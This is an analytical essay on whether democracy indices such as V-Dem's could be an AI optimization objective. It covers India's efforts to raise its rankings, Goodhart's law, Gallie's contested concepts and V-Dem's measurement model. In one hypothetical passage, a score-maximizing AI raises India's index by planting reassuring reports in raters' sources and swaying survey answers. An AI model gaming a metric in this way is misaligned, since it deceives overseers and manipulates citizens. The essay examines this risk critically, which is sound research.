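# Whether Democratic Health Can Be Measured Well Enough to Be an Optimization Objective

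## What it would mean to optimize for democracy

Several organizations publish yearly scores of how democratic the world's countries are. "Democratic health" is a loose name for what these scores are meant to measure, and people often extend it to two related goods, legitimacy and civic vitality. Legitimacy means either an authority's right to rule or people's belief that it has that right. Civic vitality is the strength of a society's associations, public debate and shared action outside the state. Most readers use the scores for information, as when a researcher looks for causes or an investor assesses risk. Some work on artificial intelligence raises another use, in which a capable system has the job of promoting these goods directly. Its designers then have to specify what counts as more of them, and the easiest way is to give the system a number to increase.

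In February 2020 India's cabinet secretary, the head of its civil service, told the Law Ministry to improve the country's standing on the Democracy Index, an annual ranking by the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of *The Economist*'s publisher. India fell from 27th in 2014 to 53rd in 2020. The order was part of a larger project in which 19 ministries monitored more than 30 global rankings, according to The Reporters' Collective's *Revealed when officials admitted India's rule of law and democracy are failing*, an investigation based on government files. In its briefing paper, the ministry partly agreed with the critics and named the criminalization of politics and election spending as areas for reform, but it dismissed the index as having "low direct value" because the scores rested on perceptions.

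Reform of that sort is slow, and officials tried other approaches. openDemocracy's *Inside India's battle to control the democracy narrative* reports from internal documents that they asked diplomats in London to find out how the EIU calculated its scores and to offer it Indian data. The EIU's economist politely declined the offer. Officials also identified seven India-based researchers who had contributed to the index and named them in government files. One senior official invited ministries to propose their own metrics, such as GDP growth. By early 2023, the government had begun work on its own democracy index, according to openDemocracy, though The Reporters' Collective could not confirm this independently.

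Suppose the ministry, or a company working for it, gives a capable AI system the same task of raising India's score on the Democracy Index. The instruction doesn't distinguish good ways of doing this from bad ones. Making courts more independent would probably raise the score. Placing many reassuring reports in the outside sources that the EIU's analysts read might also raise it, as might a campaign to change how citizens answer the surveys the EIU uses. A human official would reject some of these options out of decency or fear of exposure, and miss others for lack of time. A system with no aim besides the score would rank all of them by how much they would raise it.

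### The raters and their vocabulary

Governments, journalists and scholars regularly use democracy scores from three organizations. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based in Gothenburg, asks country specialists to rate several hundred features of political life and uses the ratings to compute five indices of democracy, each from 0 to 1. Its latest data cover 179 countries for 2025. Freedom House, a US watchdog, rates political rights and civil liberties and classifies countries as free, partly free or not free. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) scores 167 countries in five areas, from the electoral process to political culture, relying mainly on the judgment of its own country experts, as Our World in Data's *Democracy Index* explains. The EIU's paying clients include financial institutions, governments and multinationals, according to its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026),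 and it promotes the index to them as "a leading indicator of present and future risk". The scores may also affect credit ratings indirectly, because the World Bank's governance indicators draw on them and credit-rating agencies consult those indicators. In 2020 an adviser in India's finance ministry warned colleagues that poor results were pulling down the country's sovereign rating.

An *indicator* is a single scored feature of a political system, such as the extent of media censorship. An *index* is one number computed from several indicators by a stated formula. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, for example, combines indicators of elections, suffrage, association and expression with others on the rule of law and limits on the executive. Any such index is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually want. The index becomes an *objective* when somebody builds or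 trains a system to make it as large as possible.

Let *a* be an action the system could take, let x₁(a), …, xₙ(a) be the indicator scores that would result, and let I be the formula of the index. The system looks for the action that maximizes I(x₁(a), …, xₙ(a)). Democracy is not a term in this expression, so it affects the choice only through whatever connection the scores have to the country's actual condition.

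*Optimization pressure* is how hard the system searches. Comparing ten million combinations of laws, appointments and messages puts far more pressure on an index than comparing ten bills already before parliament. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how optimizing a metric can improve a system at first, until further optimization achieves nothing or does damage.

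### Diagnosis, limit and objective

The same number can do quite different jobs, and how much its flaws matter depends on the job.

Democracy measures are ordinarily used for diagnosis. V-Dem put the United States at 0.75 on the Liberal Democracy Index for 2024 and at 0.57 for 2025, by far the largest one-year fall in a US series that goes back to 1789. The indicators behind the headline figure are the most useful for diagnosis. Those for executive oversight, media censorship, and academic and cultural freedom fell most steeply, while those for suffrage and freedom of association changed little or not at all. Readers can check these findings against court records and news reports, and disagree with them. If the score is wrong, the first consequence is some misdirected attention.

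A diagnostic tool can be useful even if its results aren't comparable. The intergovernmental body International IDEA reports monthly on events that affect the quality of democracy in each country. Its *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2025) warns against comparing the tracker's evaluations between countries or over time, because they reflect each country's own context. That limitation is reasonable in a tool for showing donors and ministers where to look, but a system told to maximize the results would have no common scale on which to do it.

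When a democracy index serves as a limit, the system pursues some other aim, such as economic growth or a larger audience, and rejects any plan that it expects to push the score below a set line. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar guardrail for AI agents, in which a separate system estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is higher than people are willing to tolerate. Once the democracy score is safely above the line, the system gains nothing from a higher one, so it has little reason to inflate it. Near the line it does have a reason, because a plan that only appears to stay above the limit serves the main aim as well as one that really does.

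Someone also has to choose the limit. V-Dem reports an uncertainty range for its scores, and the range for the United States in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62. A limit of 0.55 would fall inside that range, so no one could tell from the data with much confidence whether the country had crossed it.

An objective sets no threshold at which the system may stop, so every gain counts, however small and however it came about. To a system that maximizes the best estimate, a move from 0.57 to 0.58 is progress, even though the range of uncertainty around the estimate is eleven times as wide as the step. Quirks of the index also affect what the system is rewarded for. V-Dem rates election-specific indicators, such as the extent of fraud in the last election, only in election years. If a system were scored on the annual figure, neither careful preparation for the next vote nor neglect of it would affect its score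 on those indicators in the years between elections.

People readily move between these uses. India's project began as monitoring, and one of its aims from the start was to improve the rankings. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, observes that metrics in general are useful both for measuring systems and for motivating behavior, but that using them naively to motivate behavior can undermine the goal they were meant to serve.

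### Goodhart's law

This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, and the name comes from British monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experience that followed as troublesome. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's Law* (2018), his recollection reposted online, explains that he meant the remark as a humorous aside, but the observation behind it was serious. Oil shocks and inflation could explain some of the breakdown in the old statistical relationships, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets.

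Steele (1999) points out in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities, not flukes in the data. These regularities depend on the institutions in place while the data were accumulating, and an attempt at control can change how those institutions work.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar idea independently, and arguably earlier. He argued that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples came from schools in Texarkana, where outside contractors gave extra lessons and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped being a guide to what the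 pupils knew, and the lessons got worse too.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern adapted it from a formulation by Keith Hoskin. Her version is catchier and more absolute than the earlier ones. Goodhart described only a tendency, and Campbell thought that a few official statistics, including the cost-of-living index, had held up fairly well and wanted researchers to find out why. Later researchers have tried to state mathematically the conditions under which over-optimization does harm.

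Campbell's second claim is the more worrying one for democracy, because democracy scores partly measure how the people who produce them are treated. Staffan Lindberg, the director of the V-Dem Institute, told openDemocracy that two Indian professors had asked to leave the project's advisory board after harassment by the ruling party and its supporters, and that one of them had more or less lost his university post. On Lindberg's account, pressure on a rating body damaged academic freedom, which V-Dem asks its experts to rate, whether or not it changed any score.

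### Why the question has become practical

Two lines of work on AI have brought such measures closer to use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states little by little, and calls for research "to estimate the degree of disempowerment". Chenyan Jia and colleagues have already used a language model to score social media posts for anti-democratic attitudes in order to rerank a feed. An estimate of disempowerment would first be used for diagnosis, but once people trust it, a developer can train a system to optimize it without any new political science.

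A flawed measure also becomes more dangerous when a more capable system optimizes for it. Bengio and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to AI, arguing that a small ambiguity in an instruction can grow into a serious failure when a system devotes enough computation to its plans. Much of the Indian campaign, by contrast, was halfhearted. Most of the officials invited to a June 2021 meeting on the Democracy Index did not attend, and the department in charge tried to give up the job. Indices may have been protected so far in large part because nobody has tried very hard to influence them.

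### Four questions

Four questions determine whether a measure of democracy, legitimacy or civic vitality could serve as an objective. A good answer to one does not imply a good answer to the others.

A system that maximizes democracy needs a single measure of it, or a rule for trading off several, but people define democracy differently. V-Dem computes five indices because it works with several definitions. The disagreement extends well beyond scholars. In 2021 India's foreign ministry prepared a presentation that treated democracy as a civilizational inheritance and cited the *Ramayana*, an ancient Hindu epic, as evidence of early self-government.

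Major democracy ratings disagree about recent trends. According to a comparison by Democracy Without Borders, the EIU found that democracy was stabilizing in 2025, while Freedom House reported a twentieth consecutive year of decline and V-Dem a return to roughly the level of 1978. The raters might be using different definitions, or some of them might be wrong. In *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, a working paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, Sanyal and Arora (2022) classed all three ratings as "opinion-based". The sociologist Salvatore Babones went further, telling openDemocracy that nothing in India had changed except the mood of the experts. But India's own Law Ministry complained in a briefing paper that lawbreakers were becoming lawmakers, which fits poorly with Babones's claim.

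Evidence that a democracy index is accurate comes from the conditions under which people collected it. Even if the index's scores have closely matched events for decades, they could stop tracking democratic health entirely once a system searches for the easiest way to change them.

Optimizing for democracy raises the question of who is entitled to define the measure. In November 2020 Surya Prakash, a former head of India's state broadcaster, wrote to the prime minister that India should define democracy and judge other nations by its own definition. The government had an obvious interest in that argument because India's scores were falling, but the question is still fair. V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous to protect them from retaliation, so citizens cannot ask the people who rated their country to explain the ratings. That may be tolerable in a research project whose findings anyone can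 ignore. But whoever wrote the formula for an AI system's objective would be deciding how much judicial independence is worth relative to voter turnout, on behalf of people who, in a democracy, expect to argue about such things and change their minds.

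## The argument from contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that the use of certain concepts, including art, social justice and democracy, "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses on the part of their users". If he is right about democracy, people don't disagree about it simply because they use the word loosely, and even a careful definition won't settle what an index should measure. This doesn't quite mean that democracy can't be measured, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximize a democracy score rather than just read it.

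### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie started from two disputes about a painting. If two people dispute whether it is in oils or tempera, they agree on what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they dispute whether it is a work of art, they may accept the same facts about the canvas and still disagree, because they apply the term by different standards.

He invented a sport to show that a dispute over standards can be reasonable. Teams bowl at objects, roughly as in skittles, and each has its own style, relying on speed, direction, swerve or spin. The sport has no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. But all the teams learned the game from the same admired predecessor, and each can point to something in the predecessor's play that its own style continues.

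From this example Gallie drew seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The concept is appraisive, which means that to apply it is to credit something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe its worth in rival ways, by putting its parts in different orders of importance.
4. The concept is open: circumstances may change what counts as the achievement, and nobody can predict how.
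5. Each party knows that others dispute its use and has some grasp of their criteria, so it uses the concept "both aggressively and defensively".
6. All parties trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is at least plausible that their continuing competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

Gallie added the sixth and seventh conditions to separate contested concepts from muddled ones. The rival teams have something to argue about because they are all trying to carry on the same way of playing, unlike two people who use "bank" differently, one for a riverside and the other for a lender.

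Democracy was one of Gallie's main cases. People who call a policy democratic are usually recommending it, and he listed three things they mainly take the word to mean: the power of the majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of all citizens to reach political office, and the active participation of citizens in political life at every level. The exemplar is a long tradition of revolts, demands and reforms against inequality, and Gallie noted that many different movements claim to draw on the French Revolution. He was less sure that democracy met the seventh condition, since competition over the word might only make conflicts between nations worse. He also admitted that none of his examples met all seven conditions exactly.

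Gallie thought it was confused to put the power to remove governments before equality and participation, as Western readers might. He argued that a society without competing parties or a secret ballot could still be very equal and participatory, and that its government could respond to popular opinion. This is probably the least persuasive part of the paper, because a government that citizens cannot remove has only its own goodwill to keep it responsive. But that objection is itself part of the dispute Gallie described and does not settle it.

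Gallie argued that a dispute can be endless without being irrational. A wavering supporter of one team might watch another team's brilliant display of fast bowling and change sides. Loyal supporters of the other teams would not switch, but the display would shake them a little, and they would see that their own team now had something to answer. The same evidence has force for all of them but is decisive only for the waverer, given what he already believed. Some conversions are therefore better justified than others. Still, the disputants have no general principle for deciding which use of the concept is best, whereas scientists have something like one for rival hypotheses.

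Gallie also remarked that a points system for his sport would be difficult, "if not impossible", to operate, because nobody could say whether one team's advance in speed was a greater achievement than another's advance in direction. The case against a single democracy score largely extends this point.

### Core and borderline

The label "essentially contested" later became popular. In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reported that a database search of law reviews found it applied to bankruptcy, motherhood, sustainable development and some forty other things. Most writers who used it seemed to mean only that people argue about these things a great deal. Waldron pointed out that Gallie used "essentially" to say where the disagreement lies. People who agree about what blue and green are may still hesitate over a borderline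 case, such as a blue-green tile. With democracy, people disagree about central cases too. For some, the United States is a democracy if anything is. Others object to its low turnout, its lack of proportional representation and its judges' power to strike down laws, or say that a real democracy would do more to empower its worst-off members.

Others have doubted that the idea is coherent or useful. Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu (2006), in *Essentially contested concepts*, collected the main objections. Barry Clarke argued that the idea leads to a radical relativism in which any eccentric usage is as valid as any other. Ernest Gellner suspected that Gallie's exemplar brings back what Gallie had ruled out, an agreed and fully determinate concept behind the disputed ones. Collier and colleagues replied that Gallie's conditions work better as a framework for examining a concept than as a hypothesis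 that must be right or wrong as a whole. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, went further in Gallie's defense, arguing that a history of dispute over a concept can enrich the purposes for which people invoke it.

Scholars also disagree about where the dispute comes from. *What Do We Mean by Democracy?*, an article on public administration, attributes it to political practice rather than to the concept itself. If so, a group of people could stop disputing the meaning, at least among themselves. Collier and colleagues described something close to this in comparative politics. Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy in the 1940s as a method by which politicians compete for votes, Robert Dahl later worked out a fuller list of procedures, and their successors refined the procedural definition without reopening the whole question each time. Michael Freeden calls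 this "decontestation", the process by which a concept acquires a stable meaning inside a framework. That meaning doesn't bind people outside the framework, who include most of the people an AI system would affect.

### From contested to unmeasurable

Gallie never argued in so many words that nobody can measure democracy. To get from his paper to that conclusion, one needs something like these three premises:

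1. Competent users of the word "democracy" disagree about it at the core, and no general principle decides between them.
2. Anyone who turns a country's features into a single score has to take a side in that disagreement.
3. A score that depends on taking a side does not measure democracy.

If all three are true, no single score measures democracy.

"Disagree" in premise 1 covers several situations, of which vagueness is the least troublesome. Two people with the same idea of democracy may be unsure whether a half-free country qualifies, but a scale from 0 to 1 works well enough here because it doesn't require a cutoff for democracy.

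People can also disagree over the components of democracy. Schumpeter deliberately left social and economic outcomes out of his definition, and later critics wanted them included. Whether an index includes these outcomes or omits them, someone will object that it covers the wrong things.

People can agree that elections, equal access to office and participation are all components of democracy but disagree about how much weight each should get. Better data won't settle this disagreement, because people can accept the same figures for every country and still rank the countries differently.

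Disagreement over the best example of a democracy makes a scale hard to check. A thermometer maker can test the instrument in melting ice and boiling water. If one group considers the United States a model democracy and another considers it a flawed one, they have no shared case for setting the top of the scale.

So premise 1 is true, and not only of borderline cases, but people can exaggerate its scope. The political theorist David Beetham thought that scholars had greatly overstated the disagreement about democracy, and not everybody who uses the word is a party to a reasonable dispute. Augusto Pinochet called his military regime in Chile a "protected democracy", while his opponents called it a dictatorship. Gallie's sixth condition gives some reason to discount Pinochet's use of the word, because a general who came to power by overthrowing an elected government has a poor claim to be carrying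 on a tradition of revolt against unequal power.

Premise 2 is right, with one exception. Even a scorer who weights every component equally takes a side, because other people think elections should count for more. But when one country does better than another on every component, the scorer can rank it higher without deciding how much each component matters.

### The measurers' reply

Political scientists who build indices mostly reject premise 3. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier 2001), the standard statement of their position, distinguishes four levels. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The *systematized concept* is the formulation a researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. *Indicators* are any scoring procedures, including composite indices, and *scores* are the results for individual cases. A measure is valid if its scores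 capture the systematized concept, even if they don't capture every meaning in the background concept.

Adcock and Collier used the example of Mexico before 2000, when the party that had long dominated the country lost the presidency. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 and a critic objects. If the critic thinks the score is wrong by the researcher's own definition, evidence about Mexican elections can settle the dispute. If the critic thinks the definition omits something important, they need to argue about what democracy means. Adcock and Collier wanted researchers to have both arguments but keep them separate. They also warned that researchers can't define the concept however they find convenient, because the background concept limits the plausible choices.

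V-Dem builds its indices in this spirit. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, which sets out the project's procedures, cite Gallie and accept that people agree on little beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. From the literature they extract seven principles:

- electoral: elections make rulers responsive to citizens;
- liberal: rights, courts and checks on the executive protect individuals and minorities;
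- participatory: citizens take an active part in politics, including between elections;
- deliberative: respectful, reasoned argument informs political decisions;
- egalitarian: all groups are equally able to use their political rights;
- majoritarian: a majority can carry out its will;
- consensual: the majority does not disregard minorities, and groups with divergent interests have representation.

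V-Dem publishes indices for the first five. Coppedge and colleagues report that the majoritarian and consensual principles proved impossible to measure fully "in a coherent and defensible way". V-Dem instead offers two narrower indices, one of divided party control and one of the division of power. In a footnote, Coppedge and colleagues concede that scholars could reasonably treat the majoritarian and consensual principles as opposite ends of a single dimension. If they are, a country can move closer to one only by moving away from the other, so no single direction is "more democratic".

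V-Dem's scheme also treats elections as necessary for democracy, a question Gallie left open. Coppedge and colleagues would not call a regime without elections democratic "in any sense", and the electoral index is part of each of the other four indices. None of the five represents Gallie's view that a highly equal and participatory society might be democratic without Western-style elections.

The reply succeeds for research. People who think participation matters more than elections can still check how well a score for electoral democracy measures electoral democracy, or they can use the participatory index instead. V-Dem can publish both indices, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

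Machine-learning researchers have adopted much of this scheme. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach treated fairness as an essentially contested construct and argued that disputes over its mathematical definitions are often about what fairness is. In a 2025 position paper, Wallach and a larger group applied Adcock and Collier's four levels to tests of generative AI. They argued that evaluators often go from a broad notion to a test without first stating a systematized concept, which makes the results hard to interpret. A developer who decides that a system should promote democracy and then uses whichever index is easiest to download skips the same step.

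### Where the reply runs out

A developer who avoids that mistake and states exactly which conception the system is to promote still has a difficulty that the researcher doesn't, which comes from the kind of concept democracy is. Philosophers since Bernard Williams have called concepts such as cruelty and courage *thick*, because people who apply them describe and evaluate at once. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they say little about what a thing is like. Democracy looks thick. The political theorist William Connolly observed, as Collier and colleagues note, that calling a political system a democracy both describes it and ascribes a value to it.

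Philosophers disagree about whether one can separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept. On one view, such a concept is a neutral description with approval added, so a systematized concept could keep only the description. John McDowell doubted this, arguing that someone who did not grasp the evaluative outlook behind a thick concept might be unable to predict how its users would apply it to new cases. If he was right, a written definition of democracy will fit the cases its writers had in mind but may go wrong on unfamiliar ones.

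Even on the more optimistic view, the developer cannot set aside the question of how good democracy is. A researcher can study whether competitive elections reduce the risk of war without answering that question, but the developer wants to maximize democracy because of its value. If the developer stipulates that "democracy" means whatever V-Dem's electoral index measures, nobody can object that the index measures the wrong concept. People can still ask why a powerful system should produce as much of that quantity as possible, at the expense of participation or equality if necessary. They will disagree about the answer for the same reasons they disagreed about what "democracy" means.

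The other difficulty is that an optimizer needs one ranking of its options. In an imaginary example, three countries each have a score from 0 to 1 on the three aspects of democracy that Gallie listed: the power to remove governments, equal access to office, and participation. One group of citizens weights these aspects 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, respectively, and a second group weights them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

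| | Power to remove governments | Equal access to office | Participation | First group's total | Second group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Country C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The two groups agree on every component score, but the first ranks A above B and the second ranks B above A. If *w* is the weight on removing governments and the remaining weight is split evenly, A's total is 0.45 + 0.45*w* and B's is 0.75 − 0.15*w*, so the ranking changes at *w* = 0.5. A researcher can report this without choosing a value for *w*, but a system that has to steer a country towards either A's institutions or B's must use one.

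The weights also determine how much of one component the system may give up for a gain in another. With the first group's weights, a gain of 0.1 in the power to remove governments makes up for a loss of 0.3 in participation, but with the second group's weights it makes up for a loss of only 0.05.

Both groups rank C last, and would with any positive weights, because A and B are each ahead of C on all three aspects. This is *dominance*, where one option is better than another on every conception in the dispute. It is the exception to premise 2, and it allows some firm judgments without agreement on weights. A country that abolishes elections, closes offices to a minority and bans public meetings, while improving nothing else, has become less democratic on any reasonable view.

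Dominance ranks fewer pairs of countries as the number of components grows. If the components varied independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen countries was ahead on all *n* of them would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one in four for three components and one in 64 for seven. Real components vary together, so dominance ranks many more pairs than that. For the same reason, the choice of formula may make little difference in practice. Coppedge and colleagues compared the official formula for the electoral index with five alternatives, one of which gave suffrage six times the weight of the other additive terms, and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.99.

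The high correlations among the six formulas are reassuring if the goal is to describe the world as it is, but less so if the measure is to be an objective. All six formulas combine the components of a single conception, so comparing them doesn't test what happens when people disagree about the components. The correlations are also high because countries with clean elections have tended to have free speech and free association too. The weights matter more the further an optimizer moves a country from that pattern.

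Restricting the system to changes that count as improvements on every conception would rule out the worst trades, but it would not always determine which change to make. From C, moving to A and moving to B both pass this test, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. The restriction can also block reforms that most people want, because a reform fails if it does even slight harm on one conception. If majoritarian and consensual democracy are opposite ends of one dimension, any change along that dimension would fail.

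Averaging the conceptions, which seems fairer, makes the ranking depend on someone's choice of which groups to count and how much weight to give each. The mean of the two groups' totals is 0.63 for A and 0.69 for B, so B ranks higher. Adding a third group that cares only about the power to remove governments, and therefore gives A 0.9 and B 0.6, changes the means to 0.72 for A and 0.66 for B. A now ranks higher, although neither country has changed.

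Gallie's fourth condition implies that even if everyone agreed on the weights today, people might later have good reason to change them or to add a component nobody had considered. Collier and colleagues point out that in the late nineteenth century people commonly applied the word "democracy" to regimes that had property requirements for voting and excluded women. An index faithful to that usage could have given such a regime the highest possible score, and extending the vote would then have done nothing for a system that maximized the index.

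## How V-Dem turns expert judgment into a number

V-Dem deals with the dispute over what democracy means by publishing several indices, and then has to score each country on each one. Some of the inputs are facts that a research assistant can look up, such as whether a legislature has one chamber or two. Many others are judgments, such as how far a government respects its constitution. For these, V-Dem asks experts, who often disagree, and uses a statistical model to combine their answers into one estimate.

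### One question about political killings

One of V-Dem's questions asks whether a country is free from political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to get rid of opponents. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, use it to explain how the project processes its ratings. For each year an expert picks one of five levels:

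- 0: killings are systematic, and top leaders typically incite and approve them;
- 1: killings are frequent, and top leaders are not working to prevent them;
- 2: killings are occasional, typically without the leaders' approval;
- 3: there are a few isolated cases, without the leaders' approval;
- 4: there are none.

The levels are fairly concrete, but governments hide the evidence, and an expert still has to decide when "occasional" becomes "frequent". Two experts can read the same reports and pick different levels, or pick the same level while disagreeing about how bad things are.

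V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for every question in every country. In the latest round it had 5.1 on average, according to Coppedge and colleagues. About 85 percent are academics, and at least three of the five should normally be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to a party or to senior officials. The experts work separately and give a number for how confident they are in each rating. Their anonymity protects them and makes it harder for governments to influence ratings that can affect a country's international standing.

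### The measurement model

Pemstein and colleagues combine five ratings with an ordinal item-response model instead of averaging them, because a strict expert's 2 and a lenient expert's 3 may describe the same situation. The technique comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. V-Dem's version estimates the country's condition in place of ability and each expert's standards in place of difficulty.

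The model assumes that a country has a true position on a continuous scale in a given year. An expert perceives that position with some error and then picks the level that covers the perceived value. The probability that the expert picks level *k* is

Pr(*y* = *k*) = *F*((τₖ − *z*)/σ) − *F*((τₖ₋₁ − *z*)/σ)

where

- *y* is the expert's rating;
- *z* is the country's true position that year, which is what V-Dem wants to know;
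- τₖ is the highest position to which this expert would still give level *k*, and τₖ₋₁ is the same limit for the level below (the lowest level has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper one);
- σ is the typical size of this expert's errors, so that 1/σ measures the expert's reliability;
- *F*(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*.

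Suppose a country's true position is 1, and an expert with a σ of 0.5 sets the limits between levels one point apart, giving level 3 to anything between 0.5 and 1.5. This expert will choose level 3 with probability *F*(1) − *F*(−1), or about 0.68. A second expert has the same σ but is stricter, with every limit half a point higher, so level 3 begins at 1. This expert is as likely to choose level 2 as level 3, with a probability of about 0.48 for each. A third expert has the same limits as the first but a σ of 2, and will choose level 0 about one time in ten, a rating that reveals very little about the country.

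Nobody knows the positions, the limits or the errors, so V-Dem's statisticians estimate them all together from the pattern of ratings. An expert who rates lower than the others every year is probably strict, and the model adjusts for that. An expert whose ratings rise when everyone else's fall is probably unreliable and gets less weight. The estimate of *z* is roughly an average of what the experts perceived, weighted by their reliability.

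Estimates also become more precise with more experts. If V-Dem knew experts' perceptions exactly, and each expert had a reliability of 1, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.71 with one expert and 0.41 with five. The real uncertainty is larger because V-Dem observes only the levels that experts choose. For years before 1900, it usually has just one expert per country.

The statistics also require judgment from the modelers. Like any Bayesian model, V-Dem's needs a starting assumption about each country, which the ratings then revise. Modelers usually start every country at the world average. When Pemstein and colleagues tried this, it lowered the estimates for several northern European countries with decades of perfect ratings. The Netherlands' estimate fell in 2013 and 2014, the only period in which all its raters agreed that it had no political killings. Pemstein and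 colleagues now start each country from its own average rating, weighted by the experts' stated confidence. In effect, they assume that experts everywhere use the scale in the same way until the data show otherwise.

Pemstein and colleagues also treat any period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. Experts often apply one rating to a long run of years, which the coding website lets them do by clicking and dragging. If each year counted separately, fifty identical ratings of postwar Denmark would make its experts look extraordinarily consistent. Pemstein and colleagues think their approach probably overstates the uncertainty, but they prefer that to understating it.

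The model corrects for experts' strictness and carelessness, but its developers say it "largely assumes away" other systematic biases. If all five experts relied on the same misleading news reports, they would err in the same direction. The model would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability and give a narrower range of uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

### Comparing one country with another

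V-Dem can work out which of a country's experts are strict and which are lenient, because their ratings may cover more than a century of the same years. Ratings overlap little between countries, because most experts rate only one. If all of Denmark's experts were strict and all of Bolivia's were lenient, V-Dem could not tell from either country's ratings alone.

V-Dem uses several methods to make ratings comparable across countries. About 12 percent of its experts are *bridge coders*, who rate at least one additional country over a long period. About 350 others are *lateral coders*, who rated several countries for a single year, usually 2012. Since 2015 V-Dem has also used *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented countries. A vignette contains everything an expert needs to choose a level, so a specialist on Bolivia and a specialist on Denmark can rate the same case,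 and any difference between their ratings must come from their standards or their mistakes. The writers place each vignette near the border between two levels, where strict and lenient experts are most likely to disagree. Vignettes are optional for experts who rate the period since 1900, and those who take part usually see them for about a fifth of their questions.

These links help, but Pemstein and colleagues say they still lack the data to correct fully for differences between countries and cannot rule out problems of comparability. A country's score is therefore more reliable for tracking its own changes over time than for comparing it with a distant country. This limitation matters more for a system that divides its efforts among many countries than for one that works in a single country.

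Experts also leave, and some surveys have lost more of them than others. One expert's change of mind moves the estimate more when three colleagues rate the same question than when five do. V-Dem checks for ratings that look implausible given the expert's past behavior and the other experts' answers, but it sets a very high bar for acting on the results. Over ten years, it has given zero weight to fewer than a dozen of more than 5,000 experts.

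### The credibility interval

For each country and year, the model produces 1,800 plausible values of *z*. V-Dem publishes the median as its best estimate, along with a 68% credibility interval, the narrowest range that contains 68 percent of the values. If the model is right, the true position lies outside that range about one time in three. The interval widens when a country has few experts or when they disagree in ways the model cannot attribute to strictness or carelessness. When the intervals of two scores do not overlap, V-Dem is confident that the difference between the scores is not due to measurement error.

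### From indicators to the Electoral Democracy Index

V-Dem (2026) publishes a table of the indicators used in each index. The clean elections component has eight indicators, including vote buying and the state of the voter registry. Media censorship is one of eight indicators of freedom of expression. Freedom from political killings is one of ten indicators of equality before the law and individual liberty, which are part of the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) but not the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI).

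V-Dem combines most groups of indicators by factor analysis, which estimates a single underlying quantity that accounts for how they vary together. The more closely an indicator follows this common pattern, the more it influences the result. Of the eight election indicators, violence by people outside the government shares the least variation with the others, so it has less influence on the clean elections score. That influence is calculated from how elections have varied in the past, without anyone judging how much violence matters.

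V-Dem then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1 with the function *F*, which compresses differences at both ends. A country that improves from 0 to 1 on the underlying scale gains 0.34, while one that improves from 2 to 3 gains only 0.02. A fall from 3 to 2 likewise lowers the score by only 0.02, so the early stages of a decline in a very good system hardly show in the component score.

The EDI has five components: elected officials (*O*), clean elections (*C*), freedom of association (*A*), suffrage (*S*) and freedom of expression (*E*). The formula is

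EDI = ½(*O*/8 + *C*/4 + *A*/4 + *S*/8 + *E*/4) + ½(*O* × *C* × *A* × *S* × *E*)

The first half of the index is a weighted sum, so a strong component can make up for a weak one. Coppedge and colleagues defend it by comparing Switzerland before 1971 with Italy under Mussolini. Swiss women could not vote in national elections, but people in Switzerland could organize, strike and read a free press, while people in Italy could not. The second half is a product, so a zero on any component makes it zero. The reason for multiplying is that universal suffrage is worth little if the opposition cannot run or the count is fraudulent. Coppedge and colleagues find both arguments sound and have no strong reason to prefer either, so they give the two halves equal weight.

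Elected officials and suffrage each count for half as much as each of the other components in the sum because a country can score well on them by meeting formal requirements. A country that scored 1 on both and zero on everything else would have an EDI of 0.125.

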